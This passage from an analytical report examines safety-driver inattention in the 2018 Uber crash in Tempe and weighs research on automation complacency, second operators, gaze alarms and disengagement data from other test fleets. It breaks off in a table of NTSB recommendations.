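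Victor's drivers had a clear view for about 3 seconds at 43 mph, similar to the 3.9 seconds at 44 mph that Vasquez would have had once the road straightened. In the experiment, 72 percent of supervising drivers avoided the collision. A safety driver who was watching would therefore probably have avoided Herzberg, but there was a serious chance of failure. The 72 percent can't be applied directly to Tempe, because a person crossing at night is harder to see than a car in daylight but more alarming than a bag. The participants also knew they were in a study, with no other traffic and a test leader in the car.

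Uber required safety drivers to hover their hands over the wheel. In the experiment, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not start steering significantly earlier than the others. Hovering hands would have helped a safety driver who had already decided to act, but the delay came from making that decision.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of driving by day and after dark, suggests another difficulty. Drivers use their gaze to guide their hands when they steer, and automation breaks that link. The study describes an earlier experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked farther ahead than those steering themselves. But when the drivers with automatic steering took over to avoid an obstacle, they drove less steadily and came closer in time to hitting it.

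Victor's result is mainly about drivers who were looking at the road, unlike Vasquez, but their behaviour before the obstacle appeared is closer to hers. About 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour, although a test leader in the back seat was monitoring them on video. The drivers who looked away most were often the ones who later waited for the car to act. This is some evidence that looking away and waiting too long both come from relying on the automation.

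### A simple model of supervised driving

Better software makes a supervised car safer only if the human goes on catching its mistakes. The risk that reaches the public can be written as a product:

Unhandled failures per mile = failures per mile × share of failures the human misses

In a hypothetical example, one car fails once every 10 miles, and its driver misses 1 percent of the failures. A second car fails only once every 100 miles, but its driver has grown used to it and misses 10 percent. Both cars therefore have one unhandled failure every 1,000 miles, so the public is no safer with the second car even though its software is ten times better. If the second driver missed 20 percent, that car would have twice as many unhandled failures per mile as the first.

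Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this reasoning to road tests. They treat the supervisor and the car as one system whose failures include this product. They argue that a developer who tests on public roads should produce a safety case, a structured argument that the testing is safe enough. It should show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the car's pattern of failures is one a human can supervise effectively.

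The third requirement is unusual because it means a low failure rate isn't enough on its own. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision gets harder as the system matures. A car that needs correcting every minute keeps its driver busy, and one that almost never fails is fairly safe even with a poor supervisor. The risk is greatest in between, when the car fails too seldom to hold the driver's attention but still often enough to hurt someone.

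Uber's cars were plausibly in that middle range. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a commentator's page, compares the 13 miles Uber's cars reportedly drove between times they truly needed help with the 80,000 miles Google once reported. Uber removed the second operator from the car as its software improved.

The model does not show that Uber's tests became more dangerous as a result. An increase from 0.67 miles per intervention in March 2017 to about 13 a year later would be roughly a 19-fold improvement. To cancel it, the share of failures that drivers missed would also have had to grow 19-fold, for instance from 1 to 19 percent. Many interventions were also for harmless mistakes, and the figures come from different roads and sources.

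A single miss rate also combines failures that come with an alert and failures that give no sign in the car. The disengagement to which Vasquez responded in three seconds was the first kind, and the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path was the second. A driver could catch nearly all of the first kind and few of the second and still have a low miss rate overall.

The miss rate is also hard to measure on the road, because a missed failure often leaves no trace unless the car hits something. Victor's 28 percent is for a sudden obstacle after half an hour of faultless automated driving. It is well above the 10 percent in the invented example, even though the drivers got reminders to keep watching. But it comes from one difficult situation and isn't a general rate of missed failures.

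### Complacency or a deliberate choice

A simpler explanation for Vasquez's behaviour is that she knew the rule and broke it because she wanted to. The NTSB came close to this explanation when it called her 26.5-second look "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". It then attributed her distraction to complacency without explaining how a deliberate act could result from complacency.

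The timing favours this explanation. She had a phone in the console while the car was still in the garage, and Hulu began streaming to her personal phone about three minutes before the car reached public roads. Whatever she was looking at, she had arranged some entertainment before that night's drive could have bored her. The participants in the 1993 experiments, however, missed failures because they were busy with tasks the researchers had given them, not because they had chosen to be distracted.

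Her experience of the car should also have made her wary, since she had probably corrected it hundreds of times. People rely less on automation after seeing it make mistakes. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which reports interviews with Tesla users, describes drivers who were more likely to switch the automation off after it braked harshly for no reason, including one who stopped using it for about a month. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment with 40 people, average trust in the driving automation was 3.77 during a high-risk drive and 5.72 during a low-risk one, so people evidently adjust their trust to circumstances.

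Drivers also get distracted without automation. They read messages and watch videos in ordinary cars, even though those cars will certainly crash if nobody controls them for long.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, summarising earlier research, notes that people supervising automation tend to turn to other activities, such as their phones, and that their minds tend to wander when the driving is monotonous. This suggests that a driver who watches a show and one who daydreams are both responding to long, uneventful monitoring, although only the show leaves a record.

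Using automation that works seems to strengthen the habit of looking away. In one study, people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over time they looked away from the road more, spent more time on other activities, and learned when they could do so between attention alerts. They had no researcher's tasks to do, so their behaviour is closer to Vasquez's than anything in the 1993 experiments. She also had months, rather than one evening, to learn that looking away usually had no consequences, which would explain why she might set up a phone before the drive began.

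The argument about her many takeovers is also weaker than it looks, because someone who often corrects a car at roadworks may still trust it to stop for a person. The former Tempe driver's remark to CityLab that the car would react is the most direct evidence of complacency among Uber's drivers, but it is one man's account, given after the crash, and it isn't about her.

The NTSB also compared the Tempe crash with two crashes of partially automated cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. It had attributed both partly to inattentive drivers who relied too much on the automation. The two crashes show that the problem wasn't limited to Uber. But this comparison adds less than the NTSB's other one. Investigators only examine people who crashed, so the two cases don't show how many drivers in the same position keep watching.

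An act can be both complacent and deliberate. Vasquez could have known the rule and chosen to look at a phone anyway because months of uneventful driving had made it feel safe. Deliberate choice is a rival explanation only if she would have behaved in much the same way without the automation, or from her first day alone in the car. The research makes the NTSB's account plausible, and supervisors look away from the road often enough to justify the word "typical". But the research can't establish why one particular driver looked away, and the board presented no evidence of how much she trusted the car.

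### What would tell them apart

Uber's cameras could have provided some of the missing evidence. By the night of the crash, Vasquez had driven for 234 hours, 82 of them with the automation off. The two explanations predict different things about the footage of that driving.

| Evidence | If complacency drove her behaviour | If it was her habit regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away in manual and automated driving | Far more when the car drives itself | Frequent in both |
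| Looks away from October to March | Increase with experience | Frequent from her first solo shifts |
| Looks away just after a takeover | Drop for a while | Little change |
| Video of other safety drivers on the same loop | Many look away | Few do |
| Streaming records from earlier shifts | Start after weeks of solo work | Start as soon as she is alone |

The first row would be the most informative, but even a careless driver has to look at the road more when steering by hand, so only a large difference between manual and automated driving would settle the matter. There is little evidence on the fourth row, because Uber mostly checked video of drivers someone had already reported.

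On the last drive, the car disengaged 19 minutes before the crash, and in the final three minutes Vasquez was looking down about as often as over the whole drive. If the reminder that the car could fail had made her more careful, the effect had worn off by then. This fits a habit of looking down slightly better than it fits trust finely adjusted to the car's performance, but a single routine disengagement is a weak test of either explanation.

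An experiment could separate the causes more clearly by randomly assigning safety drivers to cars that fail often or rarely, leaving their phones within reach, and counting how often they pick them up. If only the drivers of the reliable cars picked up their phones, the automation would be responsible for much of the difference. The participants would need to work under a real ban on phone use and drive the same route for weeks, because one afternoon on a test track is too short for a volunteer to get bored with the job.

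## Evidence on a second operator and attention alarms

A second operator or an alarm that tracked her gaze might have made Vasquez look up again, whatever had made her look down. Uber's car had neither on the night of the crash, and Uber ATG added both before returning to public roads. The NTSB thought a second operator could spot and act on hazards the safety driver missed, and could also remind the driver of her responsibilities. Experiments with pairs of people monitoring together mostly address whether a second person catches missed hazards, and their results are discouraging.

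### Crews of one and two

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The participants were 144 students, of whom 96 worked in 48 pairs and 48 worked alone.

Each crew flew four simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced most of these events. Six times it failed to announce one, and six times it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

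In each pair, one student, the pilot, did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the display while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. Skitka gives only the overall averages, so it is hard to tell whether pairs had a small advantage that the statistical test did not detect.

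A partner may add little, partly because both people rely on the same machine. In another experiment in the same report, students with the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. If the aid makes each member of a crew less watchful, both are likely to miss the same event. Two people in an Uber test car would both have been used to a car that usually drove well.

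Some students in the crew experiment learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. They obeyed fewer wrong instructions than students with ordinary training (2.59 compared with 3.84) but missed just as many unannounced events. The Tempe crash was closer to a missed event, because the car gave Vasquez no useful warning. Uber gave its drivers more training before it moved to solo driving and again after the crash, but this result suggests that such training does little to prevent missed events.

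Students pressing buttons for course credit differ greatly from professionals. A companion simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center used pilots and found that the errors persisted in two-person crews, but it did not test pilots working alone for comparison. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) also cites a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and two co-authors as another case in which teams had no obvious advantage.

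### Easing off when a partner is watching

Engineers duplicate critical parts because independent failures rarely coincide. If two independent parts each fail one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. People are different because each may make less effort knowing that someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing.

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people check automation more or less often when they share the job. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated chemical plant where an automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber. They could check its report by clicking on two readings. They also had two other tasks to do at the same time. Half believed they were solely responsible for checking, and half believed they shared the job with a partner at the next desk. The automation made no mistakes in the 144 trials, so the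 researchers counted how often people checked it.

| | Average full checks out of 144 | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 78 percent |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59 percent |
| Both members combined | 125 | 87 percent |

People with a partner also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person.

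That conclusion is too strong. The pairs checked more often than individuals, and a sample of 36 could easily fail to confirm a real difference. If two people had each checked 78 percent of trials independently, at least one would have checked about 137 of them. By that rough calculation, loafing removed about half of the benefit the pairs should have had.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people who shared the monitoring individually found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone. The combined team did no better than one person. But when people sharing the task expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the team did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) reports an earlier Berlin experiment in which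 people also checked less with a partner unless they expected individual feedback.

A loss of 25 percent matters most when a lone monitor is already good. Suppose someone working alone catches 90 percent of failures. Two people who each catch a quarter fewer, 67.5 percent, will together catch:

1 − (1 − 0.675)² ≈ 89 percent

The second person then adds nothing. But if someone working alone catches only 60 percent, the same calculation gives about 70 percent for the pair. The calculation assumes that the two people's lapses are independent, so it probably overestimates how much the pair catches.

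A driver who is looking at a phone notices almost nothing on the road. The second operator then has to spot hazards, and even one who has become less vigilant is better than none.

### From the laboratory to the passenger seat

Movable walls separated the participants in the 2016 experiment, and the researchers told them not to talk. Uber's crew members sat side by side and could see and talk to each other. They also had different jobs. Only the safety driver had the duty to take over, so a failure to do so would have been easy to trace to one person, but in the experiments both people had the same checking job and expected the researchers to judge them as a team.

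According to *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), loafing increases when nobody evaluates individual effort, when the task seems unimportant, when the partner performs well, and when one person's contribution duplicates the other's. Most of these conditions apply better to Uber's second operator than to its safety driver. Watching the road from the passenger seat duplicated the driver's work, and Uber said after the crash that the second operator had never been responsible for safety. The second operator also had a laptop to follow, somewhat as the co-pilots had arithmetic to do.

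The loss could be greater at work than in the laboratory. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes one of the 2023 study's researchers as saying that motivation tends to fall much more on long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Uber's test drives fit that description. Cymek told Robohub that the laboratory setting was the study's main limitation and that researchers needed to test skilled workers in their normal jobs.

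Even an alert second operator might have struggled to prevent this crash in the last few seconds. A colleague who noticed Herzberg as the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, might have taken 1.5 seconds to call out, which is slow but normal. Vasquez took just under a second to move the wheel after she looked up. If she had braked as quickly after a shout, the brakes would have come on about 2.5 seconds after the curve. That is just within the 2.7 seconds available by the distance calculation, but too late by the NTSB's stricter figure of 1.9 seconds. Late braking would still have reduced the impact speed, and a colleague might have seen Herzberg sooner.

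### A colleague who can object

A colleague in the next seat would also have had more than half an hour to notice Vasquez looking down at the phone and say something. That intervention would not have depended on seeing a pedestrian in time. The colleague's presence alone might have been enough, because many people would not start watching a show, or keep reading a phone, beside someone who was supposed to be working with them.

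None of the crew experiments tested this. Their participants had assigned tasks and no phone policy to break, and those in the 2016 study could not see each other. Older, more general research described in Skitka's report found that people often work harder at simple, familiar tasks when others are present, but may make less effort when they share responsibility for the result. In one experiment that involved watching a computer screen for brief flashes, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

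A second operator in Uber's car would have kept the driver company and shared the job of watching the road, and these two roles could have had opposite effects on the driver's attention. Whether the driver picks up a phone seems more likely to depend on having company. The driver might leave the phone alone even if both people watched the road less carefully.

Uber's record of 18 drivers who broke the phone policy is a poor test of whether a second operator prevents phone use, because the cars still carried two people for about half of the period it covers. Some of those drivers may have used a phone with a colleague beside them. Others may have been caught only because a colleague reported them, in which case the second operator helped enforce the policy. Colleagues might also tolerate each other's phone use, particularly on long shifts when both are bored.

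The second operator was thus probably more valuable for checking the driver's conduct than for watching the road. This is a judgement about how people behave at work, which the experiments neither support nor contradict. The NTSB grouped both purposes under safety redundancy, and separating them would have strengthened its case for a second operator.

### What Uber changed

When Uber ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in every car and called both "mission specialists". The company also changed how it supervised and trained them.

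| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Who logs events | Safety driver | Person in the passenger seat |
| Passenger's duty to watch the road | No passenger | Formal duty, as a backup to the driver |
| Cabin camera | Recorded video that managers seldom checked | Alarm for the driver and a report to the supervisor |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
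| Phone and disciplinary rules | Part of a general booklet | Separate policies that each employee signs |

Nauto supplied the camera system. When the system detected that the driver had looked away from the road for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to the supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. Uber told investigators that it used the system as a coaching tool.

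New employees received at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before operating a test car, and existing drivers received at least 30 hours of extra training. The course covered distracted driving, fatigue and how the two people in the car should communicate. Uber also introduced annual recertification and remedial training.

Several of these changes support each other. Moving the logging to the passenger seat left the driver with little reason to look at the tablet, so a chime was more likely to indicate inattention. Making the passenger a formal backup monitor made it clear that this person was supposed to watch the road. The supervisor's reports gave drivers the kind of individual feedback that restored good monitoring in the Berlin experiments.

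However, the camera assessed only the person in the driver's seat. The research on social loafing suggests that the passenger, whose mistakes are harder to trace, needs individual feedback at least as much as the driver does.

The two changes most relevant to Vasquez's conduct were the second operator and the attention alarm. Shorter stints and a separately signed phone policy would probably have made little difference to her.

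The NTSB called the new camera system a crucial change, but concluded only that adding it and a second operator "begins to address" the failures of oversight. That caution was reasonable, because Uber introduced all the changes at once and was then testing only on a short, slow loop in Pittsburgh. Even a perfect record there would not have shown which change worked, or whether the arrangement would work on long night shifts in Tempe.

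### Eyes on the road

The NTSB had already made a similar request for ordinary cars after the fatal 2016 Williston crash. It recommended that six manufacturers of partially automated cars find better ways to sense how engaged drivers are and to alert those who are not engaged enough. Engagement involves more than where a driver is looking, but gaze is much easier to measure with a camera pointed at the driver's face.

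The month-long Autopilot study described earlier shows one way reminders can fail. Drivers learned how long they could look away before the next alert, then used that interval to decide how long to look away.

Reminders failed differently in Volvo's test-track experiments, where inattentive drivers saw a message on the dashboard. More than a quarter of the drivers still hit the obstacle, almost all while looking at the road. The experiments had no comparison group without reminders, so they can't show whether more drivers would have crashed without them. But they show that a driver can look at the road enough to avoid triggering a gaze camera's alert and still not be ready to take over.

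In 2023, Cymek and colleagues found a similar gap between looking and noticing. They asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked first. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with a mouse, which let the researchers record where each person looked.

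The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment, then missed five in the last quarter. Students working with it found an average of 3.3 of the five, while those working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards without rushing. The researchers suggested that the students with the robot looked just as thoroughly but paid less attention to what they saw.

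Searching a still picture is different from watching a road, and the robot had drawn marks that might have guided the students' attention. But the result illustrates a limit of gaze alarms. An alarm could have detected Vasquez looking at the console, but it could not have measured how well she was concentrating the rest of the time.

### A chime for Vasquez's glances

The NTSB's timings of Vasquez's looks away from the road allow a rough test of what Uber's later alarm might have done in March 2018. "Several seconds" is not an exact threshold, so the table gives results for four. It assumes that the chime sounds as soon as a look reaches the threshold and that earlier chimes have not changed her behaviour. The distances come from the car's logged speeds, and the last column allows 70 feet for a full stop.

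| Alarm threshold | Chime in the last look, before impact | Distance to Herzberg | Time left to begin full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 250 feet | 2.8 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 185 feet | 1.8 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 120 feet | 0.8 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | 60 feet | None |

These results are illustrative. With a five-second threshold, the chime would have sounded at about the moment Vasquez looked up anyway. A four-second threshold would probably have reduced the impact speed without preventing the collision. With a three-second threshold, a driver who looked up at once could have stopped, but a driver at the slow end of normal needs about 1.5 of the 1.8 seconds to notice a pedestrian and start to respond. If Vasquez had taken three seconds to respond, as she did to the disengagement alert earlier in the drive, even a two-second threshold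 would have been slightly too late for a full stop.

An attention alarm would have been more likely to help in the minutes before the operator's final look away from the road. In about the last three minutes of the drive, seven of her 23 looks away lasted at least three seconds. If those seven include the final look, an alarm set to three seconds would have sounded six times before it. An alarm set to five seconds would have sounded at least once, during a 6.9-second look. At the same rate over the 31.5 minutes the car was moving, the three-second alarm would have sounded about 70 times.

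A driver would be very unlikely to ignore 70 chimes, especially if each one also sent a report to a supervisor. The alarm would have sounded whether Vasquez was watching *The Voice* or reading Slack. If she was reading work messages, as her lawyers say, repeated reports might have made Uber notice that requiring drivers to read messages conflicted with requiring them to watch the road.

She could have responded to an alarm by shortening her looks instead of keeping her eyes on the road. Sixteen of those 23 looks already lasted less than three seconds, and her average for the trip was 2.56 seconds. A driver who always looked up just before the chime could still spend a third of the drive looking down, travelling about 190 feet at 45 mph during each 2.9-second look. An alarm that restarts with every glance would miss this pattern, but one that added up the time spent looking away over the previous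 minute would detect it.

A supervisor would have had more time to act than the chime gave the driver. Vasquez's 26.5-second look came about 23.5 minutes before the crash and would have triggered a report under any of the four thresholds. A supervisor who read the report promptly could have told her to pull over.

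## Paid safety drivers in other test fleets

Vasquez's own conduct would explain most of the crash if she were the only paid driver who stopped watching the road, but the job itself is a more likely cause if drivers in other programmes did the same. Public evidence about other fleets comes mainly from company anecdotes, press reports and the forms that developers file with California.

### Google's commuters

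In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute, according to Waymo's blog post *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they would be on camera.

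Some of Google's volunteers broke the promise within weeks. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reported for Reuters that videos from the tests showed people napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said the company dropped the feature a couple of days after the napping incident. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Google had warned the volunteers that it would take the car away if they broke the rules.

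Google's post dates the trial to 2012, but a Waymo spokeswoman told Reuters that the filmed tests took place in 2013. Krafcik joined in 2015, so he was retelling events from before his time as chief executive. None of the accounts gives the number of volunteers or the share of time they looked away. Waymo told the story to explain why it was building cars that need no human driver, so it had a reason to choose the most alarming examples.

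Google's trial resembles Vasquez's situation in that the volunteers knew the rule, had agreed to it in writing, knew a camera was filming them and faced a penalty. Some still stopped watching the road. Unlike Vasquez, though, they were commuters supervising a car on the way to work, without pay or weeks of training, so the trial is better evidence about ordinary users of automation than about professional safety drivers.

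### A Waymo driver who reportedly fell asleep

In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo test minivan hit the median of a freeway near the company's offices in Mountain View, California, after its lone safety driver apparently fell asleep. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* relays the account from The Information, which cited two people familiar with the matter.

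A Waymo safety driver reportedly appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. He accidentally touched the accelerator, which switched off the self-driving software. A bell signalled that the car was in manual mode and a second audio alert followed, but he responded to neither. He woke when the car crashed, then turned round and drove back to the office. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo reported moderate damage to a tyre and the bumper. The driver no longer works for the company.

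Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* adds that some of the sources claimed to have seen video of the driver. Both articles rely on The Information, so they are not independent accounts. In the statement Quartz quotes, Waymo neither confirmed nor denied that the driver had slept, but the company began putting two drivers in each car on night shifts.

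The cause was probably different from the one in Tempe. The Waymo driver fell asleep rather than choosing a distraction, and the obvious explanation is fatigue, which the NTSB ruled out for Vasquez. The working conditions were much the same, though. Waymo had also cut its crews from two people to one as its software improved, and he was alone on an uneventful drive. Another safety driver told Quartz's writer about working shifts of 10 to 11 hours alone, some ending well after midnight, and finding it hard to stay focused with nobody to talk to.

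The crash also shows a limit of the alarms discussed earlier. A chime might have brought Vasquez's eyes back to the road, but two alerts did not wake this driver. A colleague could have noticed him getting drowsy or shaken him awake.

Quartz, citing Jalopnik, reported that Toyota, Nissan and Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford, kept two people in each test car at the time instead of one.

### How fast safety drivers respond to an alert

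California has by far the largest public record of safety drivers at work. The state requires developers to report how often their cars' automated driving systems disengage, whether the system hands back control or the driver takes it. In the early years the forms also included the driver's reaction time.

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. The cars covered 460,097 miles in autonomous mode, and Google's cars drove 92 percent of them. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times, while the other companies that reported times gave only upper limits such as "< 1 sec".

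| | Google | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 1.1 | 980 |
| Reaction times after a system failure | 165 | 487 |
| Average reaction time | 0.83 seconds | 0.84 seconds |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 seconds | 0.90 seconds |

Mercedes drivers dealt with a disengagement about once a mile and Google drivers about once every 900 miles, yet the two groups reacted equally fast on average. If rare failures made drivers much slower to respond to an alert, Google's drivers should have been slower.

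Later studies found similar average reaction times. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds across three studies, compared with 1.13 seconds for an average car driver's braking reaction. The three studies drew on the same California reports, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Vasquez's car disengaged 19 minutes before the crash, and she took the wheel after three seconds, more than three times the California average. She may already have been less ready than a typical test driver. But a single response is weak evidence, and the companies in California may have timed their drivers differently from the investigators in Tempe.

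California measured reaction time from the moment the car alerted the driver. Its figures therefore leave out the time a driver takes to notice a hazard without an alert, as Vasquez needed to do, and do not show how well safety drivers watch the road.

The averages also don't show the slowest responses. At Mercedes, the standard deviation was larger than the average. Because reaction times can't be negative, some must have been much longer than average, and a few drivers probably took several seconds. The slow responses matter most for safety, and a company's average can look excellent even while they continue.

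The data also include few cases from highways, where long stretches of monotonous driving are more likely. Of the 652 system failures with a reaction time, 639 happened on streets and only 13 on highways. The average reaction time on highways was 1.00 second, but 13 cases are too few to tell whether it really differs from the average on streets.

Waymo's 2015 post cites studies in which other drivers responded much more slowly. In one by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain safe control of a partially automated car, and in a federal study some took up to 17 seconds. Part of the difference is in what was measured, since grabbing the wheel takes less time than regaining safe control. Test drivers may also have responded faster because they were trained and knew someone was recording them.

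Dixit and colleagues describe the test drivers as "constantly alert" but did not measure alertness. They took their description of the drivers' training from Google's report to the state.

### Trust as the miles add up

Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times increased as the cars covered more miles, which they attribute to growing trust. This fits the laboratory research on complacency. But nobody asked the drivers how much they trusted the car, and the companies' software, routes and staff may all have changed over the same months.

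The researchers' other evidence about trust is harder to interpret. Months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers argue that drivers who see the system fail lose trust and take over more often. The same pattern would appear if poor software or difficult roads caused both kinds of disengagement. Pooling alone could also produce much of the correlation, because the data came from two companies whose failure rates differed nearly 900-fold.

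*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that automatic disengagements, in which the car ends autonomous mode, have since fallen as companies gained experience. It also cites earlier research that found the rate of manual disengagements was still high. The paper presents that high rate as a sign that people still do not trust the cars, but drivers may have continued to do their job by stepping in early.

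*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagements may become rarer because drivers come to trust the car more, even if the system has not changed. A developer could then mistake growing complacency for improving software, and might remove the second person from the car as a result.

Companies also decide which disengagements to count. Google reported manual takeovers only when it judged that safe operation had required them. Tesla told the state it had no disengagements in the first reporting period and gave no further data. The NTSB, citing Koopman and Osyk, says that a developer can improve its figure by making the system slower to give up control, which may make the car more dangerous.

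*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports that Waymo's cars drove 1.45 million miles in California in 2019 with 110 disengagements, or one per 13,182 miles. At an assumed average of 25 mph, that is about one every 530 hours. At that rate, a driver with Vasquez's 152 hours of autonomous driving would most likely never have experienced one.

Waymo's cars averaged about a thousand times the 13 miles between takeovers that Uber's cars were reportedly struggling to reach, although Uber probably counted many minor takeovers that Waymo left out. Waymo's drivers had a more monotonous job, but there were also far fewer failures that they could miss.

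### Collisions that drivers prevented

When a safety driver takes over in time, it usually doesn't make the news, so a list of notorious lapses makes drivers' performance look worse than it is. Google's early reports are a rare record of takeovers. When its drivers took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise.

Google reported 69 manual disengagements for 2014–15. By its own analysis, 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. The other 56 were also relevant to safety and involved, for example, traffic lights or giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. The cars covered 424,331 miles, so drivers prevented about one collision every 33,000 miles.

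Over the same period Google's cars were in nine collisions, and Dixit and colleagues list the test car as at fault in none of them. On these figures, Google's safety drivers prevented more collisions than its cars had, and did not miss any that its software would have caused.

A perfect score on 13 events still leaves room for a fairly high miss rate. If drivers had missed one dangerous failure in five, they would still have caught all 13 about 5 percent of the time:

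0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

If Google's drivers had missed 28 percent of failures, the share of participants who hit the obstacle in Volvo's test-track experiments, they would have had about a 1 percent chance of catching all 13, so they probably did better than Volvo's participants. This assumes that Google's simulator correctly identified which takeovers prevented a crash, and that the 13 failures were as hard to catch as an obstacle that appears suddenly.

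In February 2016, a Google car in autonomous mode sideswiped another vehicle after wrongly predicting that the other vehicle would give way. The safety driver had not taken over, though an attentive driver might also have expected it to give way.

Taking over can also go wrong. In three of the 12 collisions that Dixit and colleagues list up to February 2016, someone had switched off autonomous mode moments earlier. In October 2018 a Waymo driver in Mountain View saw a car start to merge into his lane, took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began moving to the right, and the minivan and a motorcycle collided. Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault* quotes this account from Waymo's report to the state. Unlike Vasquez, the driver was evidently watching the traffic ahead and had noticed the hazard, but he chose a poor way to avoid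 it.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reports 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1,116,605 autonomous miles in California from 2014 to 2017, or about 127 disengagements for every accident. The ratio shows how much of a safety driver's work is uneventful, but it is not a success rate, because most of the disengagements were probably not close calls.

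The record only partly supports treating the Tempe crash as one person's lapse. Paid drivers at two companies failed to watch the road, and Uber's own managers caught 18 of its drivers breaking the phone policy. But Google's drivers seem to have caught nearly every dangerous failure in more than 400,000 miles. Inattention was a recurring hazard of the job, though good performance was possible. No public figures show how common inattention or good performance was across the industry.

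### Removing the safety driver

Some companies responded to driver inattention by removing the driver. Google's trial led the company to drop the idea of a car that hands control back to its user, although it kept safety drivers in its test vehicles for years afterwards. In January 2019, Waymo held California's only permit to test with nobody inside, while 62 permits covered testing with a driver. In October 2020, it opened a service without safety drivers to the public around Phoenix.

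Removing the safety driver eliminates the risk that the driver will look at a phone, but a person may still have to supervise the vehicle. California required companies testing without a driver to monitor their vehicles remotely and continuously, so the person watching from a desk may face the same long wait for a rare failure, with less information about the road.

When Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. Uber expected Vasquez to steer or brake in an emergency, but Tesla's monitor could not do so because that seat has no steering wheel or brake pedal. The monitor's position is closer to that of Uber's second operator, except that there is no driver to warn.

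Public data provide little information about how attentive paid safety drivers are. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports do not cover collisions that a safety driver prevented or times when a driver looked away without consequences.

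The federal data also have gaps for privately owned, partially automated cars. According to the NTSB's web page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, last updated in April 2026, a carmaker can't report a crash it has no way of learning about, as happened with Ford after crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. A company that runs its own robotaxis should find it easier to know when one has hit something.

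### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It issued six recommendations after Tempe, numbered H-19-47 to H-19-52, on 11 December 2019. The day after the board adopted its report, its chairman told a Senate committee that he remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers running similar tests (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). The board had not investigated those companies, so it could not measure the risk.

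| Number | Sent to | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require anyone testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
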